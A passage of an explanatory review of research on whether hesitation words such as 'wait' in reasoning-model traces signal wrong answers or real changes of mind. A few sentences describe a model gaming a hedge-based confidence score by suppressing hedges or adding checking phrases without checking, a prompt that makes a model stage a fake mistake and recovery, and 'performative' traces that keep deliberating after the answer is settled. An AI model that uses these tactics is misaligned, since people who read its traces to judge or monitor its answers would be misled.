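SELFDOUBT significantly outperformed semantic entropy (*p* = 0.001) with about a tenth of the compute. The two methods did equally well on a second measure, which tracks how accurate the remaining answers are as a system withholds more of the doubtful ones. SELFDOUBT's lead over length combined with stated confidence was not significant overall. It won that comparison on four models whose full traces were available, but not on three commercial models that show only summaries of their traces.

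About a quarter of the 5,455 traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to right answers. Overall accuracy was about 80%, so traces with at least one hedge still led to right answers about 75% of the time. A hedge is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer, but the absence of hedges is stronger evidence of a right one, with a likelihood ratio of about 6.

One annotator re-examined the 54 unhedged answers marked wrong and judged only 8 to be real errors, which would put accuracy at 99.4%. That figure is too high, because nobody looked for mistakes among the answers marked right. The absence of hedging is also useless as a sign of correctness for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced unhedged summaries for 53% of questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 7 of 775, and three of those answers were marked wrong.

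Backtracking follows a similar pattern on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that, by a moderately strict definition, 93.0–95.8% of correct traces and 99.8–99.9% of wrong ones backtracked on the 2024 problems. Whether a model backtracks on these problems is therefore almost useless for predicting a wrong answer. The timing is more informative, since the first instance typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones.

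Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a model could distort the score by suppressing its hedges or by adding phrases about checking without checking anything. They have not tested how reliable the score would be in those cases.

### Trace length

The simplest alternative to looking for hesitation in a trace is to measure the trace's length. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested this on six reasoning models and ten datasets. Length separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did, with AUROCs within 0.02 or 0.03 of each other on average. For the four larger models, putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons, presumably because they catch partly different errors.

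Part of the explanation seems to be what Devic and colleagues call forking tokens, points in a trace where the model assigns substantial probability to several continuations. These are often words such as "maybe" and "wait". Longer traces contain more of them, and even counting how often just one token appeared, the one with the most open continuations on average, predicted errors well. Devic and colleagues warn against reading such words the way we would read a person's expressions of doubt.

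*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for keywords such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure". In one 49-billion-parameter model's traces on mathematics problems, these keywords appeared an average of 106 times when the answer was right and 269 times when it was wrong.

Devic and colleagues found that length became informative only after reasoning training, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a conflicting result. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, length predicted correctness about equally well in models with reasoning training (average AUROC 0.872) and without it (0.878). The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction, which makes the result more credible. They argue that length is a strong signal wherever a task allows answers of very different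 lengths. That may explain the disagreement, because many of Devic and colleagues' datasets consist of factual or multiple-choice questions that a model without reasoning training can answer briefly.

Length is also a poor predictor of errors when carried from one benchmark to another. When the researchers fitted the relationship between length and correctness on one benchmark and applied it to another, AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, the largest drop of any signal they measured. A trace of two thousand words may be long for a trivia question but short for a proof. Even within a single benchmark, the lengths of correct and wrong traces overlap widely. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, but cautions that length alone cannot show whether a particular answer is right.

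Access to token probabilities doesn't obviously help much. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses the rise and fall of a model's uncertainty over a trace, and reports AUROCs of up to 0.807 on two other benchmarks. SELFDOUBT achieves roughly the same by counting words.

### Hard questions

Hard questions tend to produce both hesitation and errors. This alone can make hesitation correlate with errors across questions, even if hesitation doesn't help predict which attempts at a given question will fail.

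Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy question and 100 at a hard one. It hesitates in 20 of the easy attempts and 80 of the hard ones. It gets the easy question right 90% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time, whether or not it hesitates. Of the 100 hesitant attempts, 42 are right (18 easy and 24 hard). Of the 100 fluent attempts, 78 are right (72 easy and 6 hard). Fluent attempts are therefore right 36 percentage points more often overall, but hesitation doesn't help anyone choose between two attempts at the same question.

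Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that their words of doubt could be more common on harder problems. Their word list suggests that this is part of the explanation. The 25 words that best predicted errors include "positions", "combination", "constraints" and "four", none of which expresses doubt. These words would fit problems about counting and arranging things. Such problems belong to discrete mathematics, the models' weakest area on Omni-MATH. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of the discrete mathematics problems right, compared with 78% in algebra. SELFDOUBT has the same limitation, because its tests compare answers to different questions. Its unhedged traces may have led to correct answers so often mainly because the questions were easy.

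Devic and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and report that trace length remained a strong signal. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) tested wording while controlling for the question, the language model and the length of the trace. On a set of visual puzzles, wrong attempts contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0007). On a second task, the estimate was in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion. Signs of self-correction were not significantly more common in wrong attempts on either task. Hedging may therefore carry some information beyond the difficulty of the question, but the evidence is weaker for signs of self-correction such as "wait".

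### Changes of approach

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the largest study to compare attempts at the same problem. It tests whether a model that breaks off with "wait, let's re-evaluate" and tries something else has had a useful insight. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and saved copies during training. The copies produced over a million traces while attempting cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one out.

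GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift, defined as both a phrase such as "wait" and a real change of method or candidate answer. Only 6.31% of traces qualified. In the smallest model, traces with a shift led to right answers 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

That contrast comes mostly from pooling the three tasks. About 83% of the smallest model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, whether or not it shifted. On mathematics the gap was still large, with 14.4% of answers correct after a shift and 32.7% otherwise. On crosswords it was reversed, with 20.1% correct after a shift and 9.6% otherwise. But the crossword prompt included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so in some of those shifts the model was just following the prompt.

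D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then compared attempts at the same problem, adjusting for the stage of training. For mathematics, at their most random sampling setting, the accuracy gap shrank from 11.8 points to 6.2, so about half of it had come from which problems produced shifts. The remaining gap suggests that a shift is a mild warning of a wrong answer even among attempts at the same problem.

The shift may not have done any harm. People who take antibiotics are ill more often than people who don't, because illness is why they take them. Similarly, a model may change its approach mostly in attempts that have already gone wrong, and some of those attempts might have ended worse without the change. Whether the word "wait" marks a change of mind at all is a separate question.

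To find out what reconsidering does, the researchers took each first answer and asked the model again with an added line telling it to reconsider. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. That gain is an average over all 320,000 pairs of answers, although the abstract links it to moments of high uncertainty. According to the paper's appendix, the gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain.

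Reconsidering also spoiled many good answers. About 23% of the wrong answers became right, and about the same share of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. On a test where it started out 90% right, reconsidering would spoil far more answers than it fixed if the rates stayed the same. The main comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from the instruction to reconsider, because it compares first answers with second answers, rather than second answers with and without the instruction.

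These models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which is small by current standards. The mathematics prompt also capped answers at 750 tokens, far fewer than the traces in *The Shape of Overthinking* used before they first backtracked. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro checked two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and found no consistent benefit from shifts in those either. However, they give the share of DeepSeek-R1's traces with a shift as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, so that check is weak evidence.

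### Choosing which answers to check

If someone asks a model 100 questions and has time to check only 20 answers, the traces that contain "stuck" or "guess" are a sensible place to start, even if those words only indicate which questions were hard. The words are less useful if the person already knows a question is hard, or is choosing between two attempts at it.

A model's hesitation can be a useful warning of a wrong answer even if the model doesn't understand the subject. Suppose a model hedges on every problem about counting arrangements and usually gets those problems wrong. Readers could use its hedges to decide which answers to check, but the model might still be unable to find the mistake in any of them, or to say how the answer would change with one more object to arrange.

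This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chi and colleagues' study of physics students, in which the good solvers admitted confusion far more often than the poor ones. That study compared different people, whereas most of the results on traces compare different answers from the same model. A model that often hesitates could be better overall than a fluent one and still do worst on the questions where it hesitates most. Counting hedges across models can't show which understands more, because their styles differ too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged in 99% of its summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 47%, but some of that difference probably comes from how the two companies condense traces into summaries.

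## Does hesitation in a reasoning trace mark a change of mind?

When someone says "wait" in the middle of a calculation, we assume that a doubt has just occurred to them. In a reasoning trace, the word can help predict a wrong answer even if the model had no such doubt. To learn whether the model had already settled on an answer when it wrote the word, researchers have to find out what it would have answered at that point. Of two groups that did this in 2026, one concluded that hesitation typically reflects real uncertainty, and the other that much of it has little or no effect on the answer.

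### Finding out what a model would answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, on traces cut off at random points. Its task was to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. On new traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace, compared with about 25% for guessing.

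A probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use, so they also forced the model to answer early. They cut the trace partway through, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and read off the probability of each of the four answer letters. To see how much a reader could tell, they had another language model read the trace up to that point and name the answer it was heading for, or none if the text gave no indication.

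On MMLU-Redux, a corrected exam that covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace. The model that read only the text matched their accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, in which a model is already strongly committed to an answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. The term does not imply intent to deceive.

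In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the phrase "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's output did not change.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader rose over a trace. A difference near 0 means that they rose at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning seems to have been performative even on hard questions.

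### Hesitation in confident traces

If hesitation were part of the performance, it should be just as common when the model is confident. Boppana and colleagues called a trace confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. A language model marked each step (roughly a paragraph) that contained a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or backtracking. The table shows how often these occurred per step on MMLU-Redux.

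| | DeepSeek-R1, confident | DeepSeek-R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traces | 215 | 307 | 124 | 390 |
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All three | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Hesitation was about half as common per step in both models' confident traces as in their other traces. This supports a weaker claim than the abstract by Boppana and colleagues, which says that hesitation occurs "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. If DeepSeek-R1's confident traces had as many steps as the others, about a quarter of all its hesitation would fall in traces where the probe never dropped below 90%. The real share is probably lower, because confident traces are likely to be shorter, but half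 the rate per step is still too high for "almost exclusively". The other traces also need not contain a large shift, since they would include one where the probe starts at 85% and climbs steadily to 99%.

On the same assumption about length, finding a "wait, let me reconsider" in one of DeepSeek-R1's traces raises the chance that the model was not confident throughout from 59% to 76%. This is useful evidence about the whole trace, but it doesn't show whether the model was in doubt at that step.

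Boppana and colleagues looked for sudden jumps, in which the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, and checked whether hesitation came within ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a jump as elsewhere, which suggests that they sometimes reflect a change that has already happened. They found no such link on GPQA-Diamond. Jumps did not follow hesitation much more often than usual on either set of questions.

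The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. Boppana and colleagues write in the main text that its hesitation tends to come before jumps. In an appendix, they report that it tends to come after jumps on MMLU-Redux, where reconsiderations appear in 59% of the windows after a jump and 35% of the others, and that the pattern reverses on GPQA-Diamond. They acknowledge that changing the window or the threshold for a jump changes the trends substantially.

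Changes of mind do occur in these traces. When asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, DeepSeek-R1 was heading for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it noted a difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe both switched to another answer. A reader with only the text could not have distinguished this realisation from an empty one, except perhaps by noticing that the model gave a specific reason.

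### A point after which the answer stays the same

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every single sentence. They used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. For each sentence *i* they recorded *p*ᵢ, the model's confidence in the answer it gave when they stopped it there. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

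*i*\* = the *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

If confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the boundary is the sentence where it rises from 0.30 to 0.90. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the increase. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every trace.

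Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the trace, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43–68%. For Qwen3-14B, Scalena and colleagues trained a probe that could stop the reasoning once the answer had settled. It stopped too early in only 2% of traces on MATH-500 and still skipped a median of 48% of the tokens, so the boundary must typically come by about the middle of the trace.

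The models did change their answers before the boundary. In many of its traces on MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b first favoured an answer other than its final one, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

However, Scalena and colleagues found that sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words were about as common after the boundary as before it. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after the answer had settled. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of the three models, but no word's frequency changed consistently in all three. A "wait" or a "but" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that the model's answer is still open at that point in the trace.

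To check that the later sentences matter less, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems by 1 to 5 and then forced the model to answer. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

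The design of this test exaggerates the contrast. When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to correct the errors. They left the decisive part intact when they altered later numbers, yet the answer still changed in 28% of runs when they altered half of them, so the model uses the later text to some extent. Their conclusion that the later steps have "little to no influence" on the answer fits unaltered traces better than altered ones.

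They also kept only traces in which reasoning had raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so nearly all of these must have ended in right answers. "Wait" might play a different role in traces that end in wrong answers, which are the ones a reader most wants it to flag.

A "wait" can still be useful after the answer has settled. A chess player who already favours a move has good reason to check it for blunders, even if she ends up playing it. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), a "wait" before the jump in the answer's probability usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, as in "Wait, but in this case", while one after the jump usually introduces a check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Scalena and colleagues caution that the later sentences may do something their method can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence. Forcing an answer also pushes the model to commit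 to one it might otherwise have kept thinking about.

### Hard questions and open questions

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest because they compare different things. Boppana and colleagues compared whole traces and found more hesitation where the model was less sure overall. Scalena and colleagues compared points within a trace and found about as much hesitation after the answer had settled as before. Both results would hold if harder questions made a model hesitate more throughout the trace, whether or not its answer had settled.

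Suppose a model writes 40 sentences on an easy question and 40 on a hard one. On the easy question, its answer is settled from the start, and one sentence in 20 contains a "wait". On the hard question, its answer is open for the first 20 sentences and settled for the last 20, and one sentence in 10 contains a "wait" in both halves. The model therefore writes "wait" twice on the easy question and four times on the hard one, but its answer is open at only two of those six points.

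A reader who sees one "wait" and knows nothing else should raise the chance that the question is the hard one from 50% to 67%. The chance that the answer is still open rises only from 25% to 33%, entirely because the question is more likely to be the hard one. If the reader already knows which question it is, the "wait" is no further evidence that the answer is open.

Neither group tested this explanation directly, and their samples hardly overlap. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would exclude most of the confident traces in *Reasoning Theater*. That filtering may also explain why they found that the choice of model mattered more than task difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found large differences between easy and hard questions. The explanation does fit Gani and colleagues' finding that two small models hesitated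 far more after reasoning training, even though the models' estimated confidence fell little or not at all.

One hesitation word can also prompt another. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times more probable over the next 20 positions. A run of three or four may therefore reflect only one doubt, or none if the first "wait" was a learned habit of wording. Such a habit is plausible, because *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word mostly to training data that already contained it.

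Models also often express doubt when nothing is wrong with their reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, looked at moments when a model questioned an earlier step although no error had surfaced. Across four reasoning models, an average of 24.4% of these doubts came when the reasoning had gone wrong, ranging from 15.8% in Qwen3-14B to 37.3% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgement of which reasoning was wrong. Interpreting them also requires knowing what share of all steps lay on a wrong path. If the share were 10%, 24.4% would be a fairly good hit rate, but if it were 25%, the doubts would be no better than chance.

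### Banning the words

Writing "wait" could make a model more likely to go back and check its work, even if the word is useless to a reader as a sign of doubt. Researchers have tested this by removing such words.

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but", and their variants. A program reduced the probability of these words to almost zero, so the model had to continue with something else. The table shows percent accuracy on three sets of competition problems before and after the ban.

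| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Accuracy stayed about the same. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so over five runs a two-point difference is three answers out of 150, and the gains and losses there don't mean much. Some of the gains may not come from better reasoning, because Wang and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before finishing, and shorter traces reach that limit less often.

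The ban lowered accuracy more on some visual problems. On EMMA-mini, whose problems combine images and text, accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5% for Kimi-VL, a small model, and from 32% to 28% for the larger QvQ-72B.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) studies models whose internal numbers developers have rounded to save memory, which can make their traces longer. Penalising 50 words that signal hesitation or redirection shortened the traces and maintained or improved accuracy. Penalising random words had almost no effect, so the traces did not get shorter simply because the penalty interfered with the model's choice of words.

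*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) identified internal features that promote hesitation and removed them, along with a second group of features that work with them. The word "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and responses shrank from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks.

These results don't show that models can do without checking their work. The words Wang and colleagues banned include "now", "any" and "other", which express no doubt, and a model can still recheck a step in many ways without using the banned words. They write that the ban does not prevent self-reflection, and describe a trace in which Qwen3-32B still noticed and discarded a false solution to an equation. When they instead prompted QwQ-32B to skip its reasoning, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, so the model evidently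 needed its reasoning much more than the word "wait".

### Adding doubt and training it away

A model's assessment of its answer can affect what it writes next even if the model has not put that assessment into words. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with Gemma 3, swapping the activations after an answer changed the model's confidence rating although the text stayed the same. Kim and colleagues argue that, because each new token depends on the text so far, an internal signal that something is wrong cannot affect later text until the model writes it down. The Gemma 3 result shows that this claim goes too far, though writing the assessment down may still increase its effect.

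Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that occasional expressions of doubt are enough to lead a model to certainty. Let *H*₀ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy, and *η* the level that counts as settled. If the model expresses doubt at each step with a probability of at least *ρ*, and each expression lowers the uncertainty by at least *δ*, the expected number of steps is at most

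(*H*₀ − *η*) / (*ρδ*).

With *H*₀ = 2, *η* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.1, that is 1,500 steps. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes most of what needs to be shown, namely that every expression of doubt reduces uncertainty as long as a good deal of it remains.

Their experiments are more informative. They took failed attempts at mathematics problems by two Qwen3 base models, which had no reasoning training of this kind, and cut each attempt off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through. They then let the model continue, either directly or after an inserted sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" With the inserted sentence, the model reached the correct answer in around 15% of the failed attempts. Without it, almost none of the attempts cut at 90% succeeded.

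The inserted sentence didn't identify the error, so the model must have been able to find some of its mistakes once prompted to check. But Kim and colleagues did not test a neutral sentence, such as "Let me continue", so part of the effect may come just from keeping the model from finishing. They also tested only cases the model had gotten wrong. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told a model to reconsider all of its answers, it changed about 23% of the right ones to wrong ones.

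When Kim and colleagues masked nine words of doubt in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B, performance fell by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other words instead. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues told each model to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned it on 800 of the resulting traces that had correct answers. The 32B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 80% to 43.3%, and a 7B version's fell from 50% to 30%. These drops are large even for a test with 30 problems.

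Training a model for something else can also make it express less doubt. In self-distillation, a teacher copy of a model is given the solution to a problem, and a student copy is trained to imitate the teacher without being given the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct traces, written either with or without access to the solution. The table compares the two fine-tuned models with the original.

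| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution | 20.2% | 65.5% |

In a sample of 100 problems, the model used an average of 182.5 words of doubt per response without the solution and 8.8 with it. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of these words. But the responses also shrank to about a seventh of their length, from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, while words of doubt per 1,000 tokens fell to about a third. A model trained on these short traces learns to skip steps that only someone who has seen the solution can safely skip. This might explain much of the damage, even if the remaining steps contained many hedges.

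For a more direct test, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and added a penalty for ten words that express doubt. Responses again got shorter and scores fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is decent evidence that training against these words harms performance, but the penalty also reduced the working in the responses, so the test can't separate the effect of losing the doubt from the effect of losing the checking that usually follows it.

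### Why the results differ

Banning a word changes only what the model can write at that moment. The network is unchanged, so it can still detect an error and signal it in other words, or simply recalculate. Fine-tuning on traces that express no doubt can train the model to continue despite an error. This difference probably explains why Wang and colleagues saw almost no loss on mathematics while Kim and colleagues saw accuracy nearly halve.

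It doesn't explain the loss of around 10% when Kim and colleagues only masked words. Their models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Wang and colleagues' main tests used models trained with reinforcement learning, which may make those models less dependent on particular phrases. But the tiny model in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* had also learned by imitation, and suppressing eight such words caused only "minimal degradation". The word lists, benchmarks and number of runs also differ, so the cause remains unclear.

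The type of task also matters. In chemistry, self-distillation improved scores and made responses shorter and less hesitant. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry data contained only six main types of question, which also appeared in the test. Their mathematics data contained 14,000 different problems, and they tested the models on new ones. When they varied the number of training problems, self-distillation worked quickly with up to 128 of them and cut responses to as little as an eighth of their length. With 512, it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning even on the training problems. On new problems, it did worst when the training set was smallest.

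A model that has practised a type of question many times can apparently stop hesitating without becoming less accurate. On unfamiliar problems, the same fluent style goes with more mistakes. A smooth trace may therefore come from a model that no longer needs to check its work or from one trained not to check it, and the second will sound just as sure on unfamiliar problems.

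## Where models learn their words of doubt

The argument for trusting visible doubt works only if a model that doesn't understand rarely produces caveats and false starts. But an instruction is enough to produce a false start. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which is about making a model's output less useful for training a copy, includes a prompt for a "dead-end" style. The prompt tells the model to try a wrong method, state a specific wrong number, take it back with a phrase such as "Let me restart", and then solve the problem correctly. The result would look to readers like an honest mistake and recovery, although the model made the mistake because the prompt told it to.

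Most models hesitate without any such prompt, so training must have given them the habit. Kou and colleagues looked for its source by counting how many times 120 models write "wait" per 1,000 tokens, mostly on MATH-500 problems. For some models, they also counted the word in copies the developers had saved during training.

### Reinforcement learning without "wait"

Reinforcement learning can make words of doubt more common in a model's output, but the increase alone doesn't show that training introduced them, because the model may already have used them. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model to make R1-Zero, words such as "wait" became several times more common. People described this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-examine its own steps, and reinforcement learning is a popular explanation for where such words come from.

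Kou and colleagues therefore examined 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which have only been pretrained. Before these runs, the base models wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below that threshold. For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Some of that gain is due to the prompt format, since the base model scored 35.8% with a different one.

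In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, nearly all the sentence openers of this kind were "however", so the models had not simply switched to "hmm" or "hold on" either.

This is unsurprising, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already writes. If the model writes "wait" once in half a million tokens, there are almost no instances of it to reinforce.

The exception was General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, whose rate of "wait" rose from one in 434,190 tokens to 0.29 per 1,000. Most of these uses look like real self-corrections. The same training method produced a rate of only 0.04 on a larger Qwen3 base, and a different method produced 0.03 on the same 4B base. Kou and colleagues suspect that the 4B base already had a latent tendency to write the word, since its pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning material.

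Models with about the same ability can therefore differ widely in how much they appear to struggle. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters got 75.8% of the MATH-500 problems right after reinforcement learning and almost never wrote "wait". MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, from Xiaomi, got 76.4% right and wrote the word 6.62 times per 1,000 tokens. This difference mostly reflects the text each model had learned from, so it is weak evidence that one model thought more carefully or was more confused than the other.

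### Reasoning traces supply the word

Models that learn from reasoning traces usually do pick up "wait". The table groups the models by how their developers trained them.

| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
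| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The first two rows use different thresholds. In the text, Kou and colleagues require 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens for the fine-tuned models, but only 0.05 for the models in the first row. The counts would be 1 of 18 and 14 of 14 if both rows used 0.05, and 0 of 18 and 13 of 14 if both used 0.5. Either way, the contrast is at least as strong as in the table.

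OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the fine-tuned model that fell short, wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but it opened sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. Someone who counted only "wait" would conclude that it hardly ever hesitates.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports the same contrast on AIME 2024 problems. A model fine-tuned on another model's traces often uses "wait" and "maybe" in its responses, while a model trained by reinforcement learning alone almost never does.

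OLMo-3's developers released copies of the model from every stage of training, so we can see more precisely when "wait" becomes common. The 7B version wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of the main pretraining stage. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, which uses a more selective mix of text and in this case included reasoning traces.

The earlier pretraining text must have contained "wait" many times, so exposure to the word is evidently not enough to make a model use it when solving problems. Human annotators judged only 2 of 27 uses from the pretraining stage to be reflective, meaning that the model used the word to reconsider something. After mid-training, they judged 15 of 27 to be reflective.

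Mid-training also raised OLMo-3's accuracy from 0.1% to 35.7%. The model gained the word and the ability to solve the problems in the same stage of training, so this case can't show whether a model could acquire one without the other.

### The transplant experiment

Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that almost never writes "wait", on 512 correct reasoning traces containing sentences that began with the word. The model then wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. When they deleted the word from the same traces before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.03.

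The mathematics in both sets of traces was the same, so a model can evidently pick up this sign of struggle from a few hundred examples without learning anything that would give it more reason to hesitate. This is the clearest evidence against the premise that models rarely use the wording of doubt when they lack understanding, at least for a word as general as "wait".

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote "wait", and expected the word to become more common. After 400 steps, it did not occur in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, slightly above the 74% that the same base model reached without ever learning the word.

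The word might have disappeared only because responses got shorter and it was more common in long ones. About 48% of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter responses, and the average length fell from 2,466 tokens to 767.

To check, Kou and colleagues raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and counted the word only in responses that finished. Its frequency still fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They also fine-tuned on just 64 traces. After that, far fewer responses reached the original limit, and the word disappeared again.

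They conclude that reinforcement learning penalised the word "wait" itself, but it may have penalised almost any opener that contributed nothing. When "Next" replaced "wait" in the 512 traces, training also removed 88% of the occurrences of "Next". But some uses of "Next" remained, and it became more common in the runs where "wait" disappeared, so "wait" does seem to have been at a particular disadvantage.

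Kim and colleagues found that training a model not to express doubt greatly reduced its accuracy. The transplanted word was different because the model had learned to open sentences with it in steps that were already correct. A model could lose such a word without losing any habit of checking.

### When reinforcement learning multiplies the word

Reinforcement learning can also make a model use "wait" more often if it already uses the word. During the developers' reinforcement learning of the OLMo-3 base model, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0, then fell to 12.4. In MiMo-7B, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

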